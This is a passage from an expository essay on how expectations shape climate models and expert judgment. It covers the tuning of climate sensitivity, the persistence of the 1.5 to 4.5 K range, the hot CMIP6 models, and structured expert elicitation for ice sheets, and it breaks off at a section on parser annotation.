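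The final 2.8 K was therefore partly a compromise. The stronger mixing did no harm elsewhere in the model, but for two of the other settings the group had to weigh a lower sensitivity against the model's sea ice and rainfall. The group also placed no limits on the individual cloud feedbacks because it was interested in their total. Mauritsen and Roeckner acknowledge that these feedbacks may therefore differ from independent estimates, so the model could have a reasonable sensitivity for partly wrong reasons.

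### Where the 3 K came from

Mauritsen and Roeckner write that their target for the model's sensitivity expressed the group's "collective experience" in 2014, and that they based it neither on an elaborate calculation from historical warming nor on the true value of the Earth's sensitivity. In their closing remarks, however, they say that the real target was a better match with the temperature record and that they changed the sensitivity to achieve it. They expect some readers to be worried, given the iconic status of 3 K as a best estimate since 1979.

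Both descriptions can be true. The group had reason to lower the sensitivity because of the temperature record, and they used their experience to judge how far to lower it. Some of that experience came from a rough comparison with observations, in which a model with a sensitivity of 3.5 K had warmed slightly too much. But people who had worked on climate models for years also knew what number their colleagues considered normal, and nobody can now separate the influence of the observations from the influence of that norm.

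For later users of the model, where the target came from matters more than why the group aimed for it. A sensitivity of 2.8 K in a model whose builders aimed for 3 K is hardly new evidence that the true value is near 3 K. An assessor who averages it with other models' results counts the group's 2014 expectation as a finding. Thompson's preprint mentions the case to illustrate why an ensemble is not a random sample.

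A post on RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists, says that rejecting the 7 K model was probably justified, because plenty of evidence rules out such a high value. The post does not accept tuning a model to one specific value within the plausible range. This distinction is sound, because aiming at 3 K when 2.5 or 4 K might fit observations nearly as well replaces real uncertainty with a preference.

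The group disclosed its tuning openly. In *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model to match 20th Century warming*, presented at a conference in December 2015, Mauritsen and Roeckner (2015) argued that some tuning to observed warming is practically unavoidable, so modellers might as well do it explicitly in many cases. Explicit tuning at least lets readers discount the result. If the group had not disclosed its tuning, the 2.8 K would have looked like an independent estimate.

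### What the temperature record could rule out

The finished model reproduces past warming very well. The institute ran one version a hundred times from 1850 onwards, each time with different starting conditions, and the observed temperature only occasionally falls outside the range of these runs. This match is desirable, but it is also expected, because the builders had tuned the model to this record.

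Mauritsen and Roeckner's other check is more informative, because it concerns the model they did not keep. They gave the properties of the finished model to a simple model with two layers, one for the surface and upper ocean and one for the deep ocean. When they raised only its sensitivity, to 7 K, it warmed about 0.5 K more than observed. They then strengthened the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre. This made the overall warming match observations again, but the simulated temperatures were too low from the 1960s to the early 2000s.

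The reason is timing. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while the warming effect of greenhouse gases kept rising. Strong aerosol cooling can therefore offset a high sensitivity over the whole period, but not decade by decade. (The planet's current heat gain is no help in choosing between the two versions. It was 0.76 watts per square metre in the standard version and 0.80 in the one with 7 K, and the observed value of 0.71 has an uncertainty of 0.10.)

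This is good evidence that observations constrained the group's choice, and that they were not simply defending a familiar number. But Mauritsen and Roeckner point out that a high sensitivity could still fit the record if the geographical pattern of ocean warming has temporarily held back the global temperature more strongly than they assumed. The check also supports the upper limit better than it supports the target. Mauritsen and Roeckner thought that a sensitivity of 2 K or 4 K would have given only marginally satisfactory results, so a range of values around 3 K could have been satisfactory.

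### The missing high values

If the Hamburg group was not alone, there should be fewer models with high sensitivities than chance would produce. To look for such a shortage, Mauritsen and Roeckner treated model development as partly random, drew combinations of forcing and feedback values based on those in existing models, and calculated the sensitivity of each combination. The resulting distribution has a long tail of high values because climate sensitivity is inversely proportional to the extra heat a planet loses per degree of warming, so an error that reduces this loss changes the sensitivity more than an equal error that increases it. On this view, a model with a sensitivity of 7 K is unusual but should turn up occasionally.

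The CMIP3 and CMIP5 models fitted the expected distribution reasonably well, except that high sensitivities were missing. Mauritsen and Roeckner suggest that there may have been too few models to fill the tail, that the assumption of randomness may not hold for very high sensitivities, or that modellers may have discarded such models. Their own experience supports the last explanation, but they say that nobody can tell how widespread the practice is.

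Their caution is justified because the comparison could err in either direction. It assumes that the feedbacks in a model vary independently. If a strong feedback of one kind tends to go with a weak one of another, high totals will be rarer than calculated, even if nobody discards any model versions. But the feedback values came from models that groups had chosen to publish. If groups had already dropped the most extreme versions, the expected distribution is too narrow, and the real shortage of high totals is larger than it looks.

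### How many groups tune to past warming?

*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports the best survey of tuning practices, conducted in 2014 among 23 modelling centres. Of these, 22 adjust settings to get properties such as a realistic balance between incoming and outgoing energy, and 70% called this balance decisive. The centres were split on past warming, in line with the dispute over whether data used to tune a model can also count as evidence for it. Eight (35%) rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive for development, and seven (30%) would not consider it at all. The survey covered most of the major groups, but these groups had attended a workshop on tuning, so they may have been unusually willing to defend it.

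The 30% probably overstates how many models are free of this influence, because every developer knows how much the world has warmed. Hourdin and colleagues describe how a group can improve the match to observed warming without formally tuning to it. It can stop adjusting a sensitive setting once the warming looks right, replace a component that it suspects of causing an unrealistic sensitivity, or choose which processes to include. Mauritsen and Roeckner admit to some of this in their institute's earlier work. While preparing the previous model, the developers left alone certain settings that they thought would alter cloud feedbacks. For a long time they also saw little reason to add the effects of aerosols on clouds, because the simulated warming seemed reasonable without them. Nobody would list such a decision as tuning, but it resembles the spreadsheet user's decision to stop checking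 when the answer looks right.

Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017), in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six US modeling centers*, found that American centres differ considerably in whether they explicitly use the historical record. NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies did not tune for climate sensitivity or past warming. The Department of Energy's team monitored its model's sensitivity during development. It had not yet seen an unacceptable value, but planned to examine the model more closely if it did. This extra scrutiny is sensible, but it can bias a collection of models because results that look acceptable are checked less.

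The Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton let expectations guide the development of its CM3 model, but still reported a result that missed its target. When its scientists developed the model's atmosphere, they wanted a ratio of forcing to feedback close to that of their previous model, because that model had simulated past warming reasonably well. This created a feedback loop in which an earlier model helped set the target for the next. But CM3 still warmed too little over the twentieth century, because its aerosols had a strong cooling effect through clouds, and the laboratory submitted it to CMIP5 anyway. Tests on the finished model showed that a different threshold for turning cloud droplets into rain would have produced more realistic warming. According to Hourdin and colleagues, however, the droplets would have had to be smaller than observations support.

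Heavy tuning can also make a model harder to improve. Tuned settings make the model's errors partly cancel, so replacing a flawed component with a better one may lower its scores. A group that judges by the scores will be tempted to keep the old component. Hourdin and colleagues warn that tuning can delay new ideas this way. They also warn that if the whole community agreed on one set of targets, the spread between models would shrink, which would hide the uncertainty without reducing it.

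They also complained that CMIP5 had not required groups to document their tuning, and suggested two reasons why groups say little about it. Modellers tend to see tuning as the dirty part of the job, closer to engineering than to science, and some may fear that openness would help people who want to discredit climate projections. Without a record, nobody can tell which models in an ensemble match past warming because modellers tuned them to do so.

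### Errors that cancel in the past but not in the future

A modelling group can match past warming with the wrong climate sensitivity if it also uses the wrong forcing. Forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by outside influences such as greenhouse gases and aerosols. Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, compared simulations of the twentieth century and found that total human-caused forcing differed between models by a factor of two. The more sensitive models tended to have weaker forcing. Much of the difference in forcing came from aerosol forcing, which varied threefold between models.

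Models with different sensitivities can show the same past warming if their aerosol cooling also differs. Hourdin and colleagues approximate warming as the forcing divided by the sum of the extra heat the planet loses to space per degree of warming and the heat the deep ocean absorbs per degree. If doubling carbon dioxide adds 4 watts per square metre, two invented models with sensitivities of 2.5 K and 5 K lose 1.6 and 0.8 watts per degree to space. Suppose the ocean absorbs 0.7 watts per degree in both, and greenhouse gases have contributed 3 watts so far. Both models will then show 0.85 K of past warming if aerosol cooling is about 1.0 watt in the first and about 1.7 watts in the second.

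If the greenhouse contribution then doubles to 6 watts while clean-air laws remove the aerosols, the first model warms by 2.6 K in total and the second by 4.0 K. Their results for the past agreed because their errors, or at least their differences, cancelled, which no longer happens once the aerosols are gone.

Kiehl's result does not quite prove that modellers adjusted one quantity to suit the other, although some critics have read it that way. An honest group looking for every combination of sensitivity and aerosol cooling consistent with the temperature record would find the same pattern, because a high sensitivity with weak aerosol cooling would have produced too much warming. Steele and Werndl would point out that using the record to exclude such combinations is legitimate. The mistake is to then take the ensemble's good match with the twentieth century as a sign that its sensitivities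 are right.

The pattern also weakened. In CMIP3 the correlation between sensitivity and forcing was only about −0.5, and Hourdin and colleagues describe the CMIP5 results as less straightforward. Mauritsen and Roeckner see fewer signs of deliberate compensation in the later simulations and think it unlikely that modelling centres in general had explicitly tuned to past warming. Groups may have become more careful after Kiehl's work, or they may have begun calculating aerosol effects inside the model instead of choosing them, which makes the total harder to control. Modellers still have some choice even when they don't tune to past warming. *GISS-E2.1* reports that the final round of tuning for one configuration of a recent NASA model set the effect of aerosols on clouds to −1 watt per square metre for the year 2000, the same value as in the previous generation.

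### Why did 1.5 to 4.5 K last so long?

The range of climate sensitivity that modellers had in mind for decades dates from 1979, when a US National Academy of Sciences committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the effects of carbon dioxide. Sherwood and Forest, in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, recount that the committee started with two early climate models and examined how the processes missing from them might raise or lower the sensitivity. It kept the models' average as its best guess and allowed for a large uncertainty, which gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 K. The IPCC's assessments repeated this range, except that the 2007 report raised the lower end to 2 K and the 2013 report returned it to 1.5 K.

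In *Anchoring devices in science for policy* (1998), Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued that the estimated range for climate sensitivity, 1.5 to 4.5 K, stayed the same while the science behind it changed a great deal, partly because a stable number was useful. Lahn summarises how this worked in *Boundary Objects*. Climate sensitivity began as a convenient way to compare models. When scientists had to explain the models to governments, it became shorthand for how much warming to expect, and in 1995 the IPCC's chairman presented the range as a key message to the first UN climate conference. Policymakers now treated climate sensitivity as a measurable property of the Earth, which created demand for research to narrow the range. Modellers and officials could use the same number while understanding it differently.

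The meaning of the range changed while the numbers stayed the same. Charney's committee attached no clear probability to it in 1979, but by 2013 the IPCC was stating at least a 66% chance that the true value lay inside it. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a range that a few scientists had agreed on using two models was still the correct 66% range after three decades of research.

Sherwood and Forest offer a less suspicious explanation, which is that the evidence conflicted. Estimates from the historical temperature record tended to be low, while those from past climates and from models tended to be high, and many climate scientists did not fully trust the evidence from past climates. The IPCC reviews published research but may not do new research of its own, which limited how far it could combine the estimates statistically. It therefore had good reason to keep the existing wide range.

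These explanations are compatible, but the change in the IPCC's 2021 report helps to weigh them. That report narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4 K, largely on the strength of a 2020 assessment that combined all the main lines of evidence in one calculation. According to Sherwood and Forest, the narrowing came partly from new evidence and partly from the new method. So the old range had been wider than a systematic use of the evidence would have made it, and the community gave it up once someone had done the work. That fits neither a range fixed by habit alone nor one that simply followed the evidence. (Sherwood led the 2020 assessment, so he is hardly a neutral judge of it.)

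The new range lies entirely within the old one, which fits poorly with the theory that the feedback loop causes overconfidence. If the new range is right, the long-lived consensus was too cautious. Anchoring can keep a range too wide as well as too narrow. The middle of the range was 3 K in 1979, and the IPCC's best estimate was still 3 K in 2021. We cannot tell from the history of the range whether this is because Charney's committee was right or because its number influenced later estimates.

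Overconfidence is easier to find in individual studies. Sherwood and Forest describe papers that reached very different probability distributions for climate sensitivity, sometimes barely overlapping, from essentially the same evidence. Each paper chose one plausible set of assumptions and ignored the others, so its stated uncertainty left out structural error. They think studies since 2020 that claim to have narrowed the range further still have this problem. Whatever its other faults, the IPCC's wide range protected readers from this overconfidence.

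### The models that came out too hot

Around 2019 and 2020, groups began to publish results from CMIP6, the next round of models, and several of the models had unusually high sensitivities. Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* quotes climate scientist Zeke Hausfather as saying that about 20% of the models had sensitivities of 5 K or more. Hardly anyone had planned this. The new models represented ice, water and clouds in more detail than earlier ones, and a comment that Palm (2022) excerpts for NASA explains that improving a single process can change a model's sensitivity. Mauritsen and Roeckner cite evidence that many groups had changed how they modeled clouds outside the tropics in a similar way, so the high values were not random outliers.

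CMIP6 was a natural test of the feedback loop. A fifth of its models came out far above the accepted range for climate sensitivity, so modellers do not always tune surprising results away. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that several of these sensitive models were too cold in the later twentieth century, as their own simple model had been when they combined a sensitivity of 7 K with strong aerosol cooling. Any group that looked at its model's temperature curve would have noticed this, but these groups still submitted their models.

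The test shows only what groups submitted, which is a serious limitation. The Hamburg group submitted its 2.8 K version to CMIP6, and outsiders know about the 7 K version only because the group described it in a paper. Other groups may have had similar versions that they never mentioned. A sensitivity of 5 K is also probably easier to publish when other groups are doing the same, which would make the filter weaker when many models change together than when a single group gets a strange result.

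The response to the new results is more contested. Williams and Grant describe some hesitancy to "believe" them, and in its 2021 report the IPCC stopped treating all models as equally plausible. BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?* calls this the end of "model democracy". The IPCC based its main warming projections on a combination of model results and other evidence. In *Climate simulations*, Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) urged others to do the same rather than use the plain average of all models as the main projection.

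Their proposal addresses a practical problem. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models*, by the same group, explains that an adjusted global warming figure is of little use to someone who studies local floods or daily heat extremes. Such researchers need the full output of particular models, and if they use whatever is in the archive, the hot models will influence their results. Lange (2022), in *Too Hot To Be True*, points out that climate impact studies based on CMIP6 find effects that appear earlier and are larger by 2100 than those in studies based on CMIP5.

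Assessors discounted hot models whose results modellers had not removed earlier. If they had done so because older models gave lower values, that would have been an example of the feedback loop. But Lange lists evidence from past climates, observed surface temperatures, ocean heat and studies of physical processes. Sherwood and Forest describe a very sensitive model that predicted changes in past climates far larger than the geological evidence allows, while an improved version with a sensitivity of 4 K did well. The geological evidence is a reason to distrust the first model regardless of what modellers are used to.

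The observational evidence is weaker against some hot models than others, though. Some studies reject high sensitivities because most CMIP6 models have warmed too fast in recent decades. Sherwood and Forest object that these studies overlook the pattern of ocean warming, which current models struggle to reproduce. If nearly all models get this pattern wrong, a hot model can warm too fast because of that shared error rather than its high sensitivity.

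Giving a model less weight also does less damage than discarding it. The results remain in the archive, the reasons are public, and anyone who disagrees can put the model back. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) disagreed with Hausfather and colleagues in a letter entitled *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. Williams and Grant also think the hot simulations are valuable, because they allow researchers to ask what would happen if the sensitivity were very high. A planner designing a flood barrier may want to know about a 5 K world even if it is unlikely, but someone who needs a best estimate should not let a fifth of the models pull it upwards.

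The spread of climate sensitivity across models grew from CMIP5 to CMIP6, while the IPCC's range shrank. If models and expert judgment formed a closed loop, the two would have moved together. In 2021 at least, the IPCC had enough other evidence to overrule a good part of the ensemble.

The danger may lie in the next round, CMIP7. Modelling groups are preparing for it knowing that assessors are likely to discount a sensitivity of 5 K. Closer agreement among the CMIP7 models would not by itself show whether their clouds are more realistic or the groups have learned which results not to submit.

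Good tuning records could help show how expectations shape a model. *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery* (2025) gives an example from ICON, a German model whose physics still largely derives from the Hamburg atmosphere model. In the starting version, the developers could balance the energy budget only by letting both incoming sunlight and outgoing heat be too large, and the average cloud cover of 59.3% was unacceptably low. They then varied 13 settings by hand, using about 300 simulations, to obtain a baseline for judging an automatic method. Automatic tuning still requires judgment because, as Hourdin and colleagues stress, someone has to choose the targets and decide how much each one counts. For studying the feedback loop, the most valuable entry in a tuning record is the climate sensitivity of the versions that a group abandoned. Mauritsen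 and Roeckner published theirs for each experiment, along with the notes they took as they worked.

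## Do formal surveys of experts give an independent check on models?

Formal surveys of experts are a partial check on models. Researchers call these surveys expert elicitations if they follow a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges. They can add knowledge that the models lack, and they record what each expert thought, which the informal judgments behind model tuning rarely do. But the experts have usually learned from the same models, so a survey that agrees with an ensemble of models doesn't confirm it in the way a new measurement would.

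### How an elicitation runs

The organisers first have to choose experts whose knowledge can support a prediction, which is a stricter requirement than knowing a lot about the subject. For a question about the future of an ice sheet, many of the obvious candidates have built, run or evaluated ice-sheet models, so they are already familiar with model results when the survey begins.

The organisers then share evidence so that everyone answers the same question with the same facts. This evidence may include observations, published projections and descriptions of models. Organisers often also warn the experts about common errors of judgment, such as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial estimate.

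The experts answer in quantiles, which are values that the true answer has a stated probability of falling below. Many climate elicitations ask for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert who gives 10, 50 and 180 cm for sea level rise thinks there is a 5% chance of less than 10 cm, an even chance of more than 50 cm, and a 5% chance of more than 180 cm. Experts may start from model results, for example by recalling the average of some simulations and widening a range around it until it feels right.

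Finally, the organisers combine the answers, and their method can matter as much as the answers. Suppose one expert gives a 90% range of 12–28 cm and another gives 72–88 cm, both with normal distributions. Averaging the two probability distributions gives a 90% range of 14–86 cm, which reflects the disagreement. Averaging the quantiles gives 42–58 cm, a narrow range that both experts consider practically impossible. If someone later averages the survey result with an ensemble of models, whatever the experts took from those models counts twice.

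### What surveys of climate sensitivity found

Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010), in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories of radiative forcing*, interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face, after an e-mail survey and a briefing on judgment under uncertainty. Ten of the 14 gave a climate sensitivity above 4.5 K a higher probability than the figure of about 0.17 implied by the IPCC's 2007 report. The report called 2 to 4.5 K the likely range, and the 0.17 assumes that "likely" means a probability of two-thirds and that the remaining third divides equally between the two ends.

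Climate scientists could draw on observations, past climates and physical theory as well as on models, and we can't tell from a single probability how much each contributed. But the ten scientists can't simply have copied the models of the time, because they gave a substantial probability to values outside the CMIP3 ensemble's range of 2.1 to 4.4 K.

This is good evidence that experts add something to the models, but not that what they add is correct. The ranges in the IPCC's 2021 report imply a probability between 5% and 17% that values exceed 4.5 K, lower than the ten scientists' figures.

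Millner, Calel and colleagues (2012), in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, asked 29 experts for percentiles of climate sensitivity and got answers similar to those Zickfeld and colleagues had collected. Both sets of estimates were substantially higher than those Morgan and Keith collected from 16 experts in 1995. The IPCC's range hardly changed over the same period, so the surveys may have detected a change of opinion that the official range did not reflect, although different people answered each time.

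The study's main purpose was to test whether a single probability can express what an expert knows. It adapted a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist. One urn holds five red and five blue balls, and another holds ten red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, which implies that they give red a probability of one half in both. Yet they would rather bet on red from the first urn than from the second. No set of probabilities can explain both choices. These people prefer known odds to unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

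Millner and colleagues replaced the second urn with the climate. An expert whose median was 3 K, for example, first chose between a bet that paid $50 if the true sensitivity was higher and one that paid $50 if it was lower. If she was indifferent, she then chose between the climate bet and a bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls. If she really thought there was a 50% chance that the sensitivity was above 3 K, she should have been indifferent again. The experts faced similar choices at their 5th and 95th percentiles.

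Five of the 29 experts (17%) made choices about the climate that no single probability could explain, and nine (31%) made such choices on Ellsberg's original problem. Three of those nine were also inconsistent about the climate, compared with two of the other twenty. If the inconsistent climate choices had been random slips, both groups should have made them at about the same rate. A difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. For the 95th percentile alone, the figure was 4.5%.

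Ambiguity is to be expected at the higher end, because past observations constrain it least. But the overall comparison is between three people and two, so one different answer could have changed the conclusion. Single probabilities also worked for 24 of the 29 experts. Millner and colleagues deliberately chose one of the best-studied quantities in climate science, and they expect more ambiguity elsewhere. They found no sign that experts with wide ranges were more often inconsistent, so asking experts to widen their ranges would not solve the problem. They suggest asking experts who fail the test for a range of probabilities instead of one number.

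An expert may say "5%" because she has thought hard about the odds or because the form asks for a 95th percentile. The combined distribution treats both answers alike, so people who use it cannot tell which kind they are relying on.

### When experts judge the models themselves

Other elicitations ask experts directly which models they trust. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (Whitehead and Curtis, 2022) describes one that Ye and colleagues ran in 2008 for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste storage site in Nevada. Seven experts, five specialists in a technical aspect of the problem and two generalists, judged which of five groundwater models was most realistic. They received information about the models a month in advance, could ask for more reading or discussion, and were trained on three common biases before answering seventeen questions.

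Despite this preparation, the experts disagreed clearly about how plausible the models were. Ye and colleagues saw no overconfidence, but couldn't tell whether anchoring had affected the answers. The disagreement is evidence against the worry that experts who study the same models will all come to favour the same one. But it also means that any combined ranking depends heavily on which experts the organisers invited.

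Such disagreement may come partly from experts' specialities. In 2007, Bond and colleagues reported how 412 people had interpreted a seismic image, the kind of picture that geologists make from reflected sound waves. The researchers had made the image from an artificial geological section, so they knew the correct answer. The participants ranged from master's students to people with more than 15 years' experience. Only 21% of them identified the correct geological setting, and participants' answers tended to follow their specialities. For example, a doctoral student who worked on salt structures saw a salt body.

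Whitehead and Curtis caution that the participants lacked the background data they would normally have, so the low success rate is weak evidence of how experts perform in ordinary work. The link between participants' specialities and their answers is harder to dismiss. If people most easily recognise what they have studied, an expert who has spent years with one family of models may find its behaviour more realistic than an outsider would.

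In climate research, experts have been more reluctant to choose between models. Sebok, Pastén-Zapata and colleagues (2022), in *Use of expert elicitation to assign weights to climate and hydrological models*, asked climate modellers and hydrologists to weight models for five places in Europe, first individually and then by seeking a consensus. The climate modellers agreed on equal weights because they could not tell the models apart, while the hydrologists were more willing to give models different weights. The climate modellers also wanted studies to use as many climate models as possible, to cover the full range of uncertainty.

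Equal weighting may still be overconfident. One of the paper's referees objected that the spread of the models does not cover the full uncertainty about the real world. Another suspected that the climate modellers would have been more willing to choose between models if they had seen how well each one reproduced observed air circulation and trends. This seems plausible, and it would mean that the equal weights resulted from what the briefing pack left out. The same referee pointed out that with six experts in each group, the difference between the two disciplines is not robust.

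### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Nobody can yet check an expert's range for the year 2100, but survey organisers can test her on quantities in her field whose true values they know or will soon learn. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, the Classical Model, in which each expert gives percentiles for some of these quantities. The organisers score her on them and use the scores to weight her answers to the survey's main questions.

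The score has two parts. For statistical accuracy, the organisers count how often the true values fall into the four intervals that an expert's three percentiles create. The expected shares *p* are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If her actual shares over *N* questions are *s*, the mismatch is

*I* = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

summed over the four intervals. For an accurate expert, 2*N* × *I* approximately follows a standard distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). Her score is the probability that an accurate expert would do at least as badly by bad luck, so it runs from 0 to 1.

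A short test can miss serious overconfidence. If an expert answers ten questions, about one true value should fall outside her 90% ranges. An overconfident expert might have four outside, two on each side, with the other six divided evenly around her medians. Her score would be 0.10, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for rejecting a claim of accuracy. If she missed at the same rate on twenty questions, her score would drop to 0.006.

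The other part is informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. Without it, an expert could score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The organisers multiply the two parts and give no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a chosen threshold. In the long run, an expert gets the highest expected score by giving her honest opinion.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, compared results from 33 elicitations. Accuracy varied widely between experts, and many scores were below the 5% threshold. Overconfident experts typically give ranges that miss too many true values, but a low score doesn't prove overconfidence, because an expert whose ranges are all shifted in one direction will also score badly.

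The comparison favours performance weights partly because the same questions set the weights and test the result. Eggstaff and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the test questions from each of 62 elicitations in every possible way, using one part to set the weights and the rest to compare them with equal weights. Bamber and colleagues report that performance weights also did better on these held-out questions. All three authors had a stake in the method, but the study's design is sound, and the finding gives organisers a reason to weight experts by performance rather than equally.

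Testing the weights on held-out questions does not show that they still work for the distant future. The held-out questions come from the same set as those used to determine the weights, and all have answers that people can look up or will soon learn. Experts who give realistic ranges on such questions may well do so for the year 2100 too, but that doesn't mean they understand how an ice sheet behaves at temperatures nobody has observed. If every expert on a panel leaves out the same process, the scoring can still give more weight to those with the most realistic ranges on other questions, but no set of weights will add the missing process to the combined estimate.

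Bamber and colleagues compare the method to giving climate models more weight if they reproduce past temperatures well. The comparison is fair, so the method is as hard to trust outside the record as those models are.

### Ice sheets, where experts know things the models lack

Ice sheets are a good case for expert judgment because the numerical models of the 1990s did not reproduce the rapid changes that satellites recorded in Greenland and West Antarctica during that decade. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections of Future Sea Level Rise*, add that scientists will probably never fully observe the conditions under an ice sheet, which affect how it responds to warming.

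Experts also have evidence that is hard to build into a model. About 14,500 years ago, sea level rose 2 to 4 cm a year for several centuries, or 8 to 15 m in total. Some ice sheet must have become unstable, but researchers don't know exactly which one or why, so modellers can't easily turn the event into an equation. Experts can still treat it as a reason not to rule out rapid ice loss.

Bamber and Aspinall published an expert elicitation on ice sheets in 2013. The experts gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for contributions to sea level under several warming scenarios up to 2100 and 2200, and the organisers weighted the experts by Cooke's method. De Vries and van de Wal criticised this in 2015, saying that the weights reflected the experts' own estimates of their expertise. They proposed a "consensus" distribution that fitted a smooth curve through the experts' percentiles.

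In their reply, Bamber and colleagues say the panel did rate its own expertise but the analysis never used the ratings. They also argue that if de Vries and van de Wal fitted their curve by least squares, as is usual, the consensus distribution is just an average of the experts' quantiles. Such an average can hide disagreement, as in the example of the two experts who gave 12–28 and 72–88 cm. When Bamber and colleagues averaged quantiles in the 33 elicitations, the result failed the accuracy test at the 5% level in 18 and at the 0.1% level in nine.

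The reply is convincing about this way of combining answers, but its evidence comes from questions with known answers. De Vries and van de Wal reasonably worried about how much a headline number depends on how the answers are combined.

A larger elicitation followed in 2018, with 22 experts across two workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain. They estimated snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea separately for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, for worlds 2°C and 5°C warmer by 2100. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reported the following contributions by 2100.

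| Warming by 2100 | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

When the expansion of seawater and melting glaciers were included, the 5°C case implied about a 10% chance that the sea would rise by more than 2 m.

The 2013 and 2019 studies are not independent replications, because they share two organisers and a weighting method. They also use different scenarios and break the problem into processes differently, so a change between their upper estimates would be hard to interpret.

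Some of the answers in the later study went beyond what modellers would have expected. For Greenland's melting in the 2°C world, the experts gave a median of 4.4 cm but a 95th percentile of 36 cm. The 2022 analysis calls this surprising because researchers regard this part of the ice budget as comparatively well understood, but it also notes that models given the same 1980–2012 weather had produced amounts of meltwater that differed by a factor of three. The experts may have been more sceptical than the modellers, or they may have interpreted the disagreement between models correctly.

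### Did the ice-cliff model raise the upper estimates?

In 2016, two years before the workshops, DeConto and Pollard published the first numerical simulation to include a process called marine ice cliff instability. Floating ice shelves hold back many Antarctic glaciers. If the shelves disappear, the glaciers may end in cliffs so tall that they collapse under their own weight, exposing more cliffs behind them. With this process included, the model projected that Antarctica would raise sea level by 105 cm by 2100. An earlier study had put the physically plausible upper limit for Antarctica at 62 cm.

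The evidence is not enough to show that the model raised the experts' upper estimates, which would be a clear case of the feedback loop. The organisers listed ice cliff instability among six influences on the flow of ice and asked the experts to rank them, so the experts certainly considered it. The University of Bristol, where Bamber worked, announced that the exercise had identified the process as potentially critical. The GlobalMass project, which published a summary of the study, attributes the high estimate for 2200, more than 7.5 m under high emissions, partly to poorly understood processes of this kind.

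None of this shows that any expert would have given a lower number without the 2016 model. For Antarctic ice flow in this century, the experts ranked the weakening of the floating shelves first. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the ice-cliff model dominated their thinking, because losing the shelves is what would expose the cliffs, and because not every expert answered the ranking questions. To measure the model's influence, the organisers would have needed each expert's percentiles from before and after it appeared, or a second set of answers that left out the ice-cliff process.

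The evidence from the model has since weakened somewhat. In 2021, DeConto and colleagues published new simulations in which the 95th percentile for Antarctica was 60 cm, close to the old plausibility limit. Other researchers dispute how much the process mattered in the past and whether it applies to Antarctica today. The experts' 2018 estimates have not changed, and without a record of how the experts reached them, nobody can work out how far to adjust them for the revision. There is reason to change an expert's 95th percentile if it was based on the 105 cm, but not if it was based on ancient sea levels.

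### Should judgments correct the models?

Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson base their case for using expert judgment in local projections on the IPCC's 2013 adjustment of its global temperature range. If the experts closest to the models did not accept the raw output for the global average, a city planning its drains has even less reason to accept it for one district. The argument is strong, but it doesn't show that experts know how large the correction should be.

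*Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change* (Oppenheimer, Little and Cooke, 2016) proposed a formal way to make such corrections and applied it to Antarctic ice loss. The technique, probabilistic inversion, reweights model runs so that their distribution matches the experts' percentiles, while keeping the weights as close as possible to the original ones.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 equally weighted runs exceed 50 cm, but the experts give this a probability of 5%. The method multiplies the weight of each of the 10 runs by five and slightly lowers the weights of the other 990. The reweighted runs keep their physical detail, such as when and where the ice melts, but match the experts' probability of exceeding 50 cm. Anyone can see how much the experts' judgment changed the model's results, which is an improvement on adjustments people make in their heads.

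But changing the weights doesn't add runs, so if no run exceeds 50 cm, no set of weights will give that outcome a probability of 5%. In that case, the modellers have learned that experts take seriously an outcome their model cannot produce. A corrected distribution also matches the experts by construction, so neither the modellers nor the experts can cite the match as support. And if the experts chose 5% because of an earlier version of the same model, the correction passes the old model's error on to the new one.

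Recording experts' reasons along with their numbers could guard against some of this. Lam and Majszak (2022), who reviewed elicitations on climate tipping points, stress that the procedure has uses other than producing numbers. For checking a model, the reasons may be more useful than the numbers. Modellers can test against a 95th percentile that an expert traces to ancient shorelines, but they should give little extra weight to one she can trace only to other simulations, however well she scored on the test questions.

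## What happens when experts see a model's answer before giving their own?

Experts who see a model's answer first tend to give answers closer to it. If researchers then treat the experts' answers as correct, the model scores better than it should. Nobody recorded what the ice-sheet experts believed before the ice-cliff model appeared, but experiments can collect judgments made with and without a model's output. The models in these experiments are programs that analyse sentences, classify images or answer questions.

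### An early demonstration with grammar

A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. Researchers score parsers by comparing their output with reference answers. To save time, annotators often produce these answers by correcting a parser's output instead of analysing each sentence from scratch. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested how this affects the scores.

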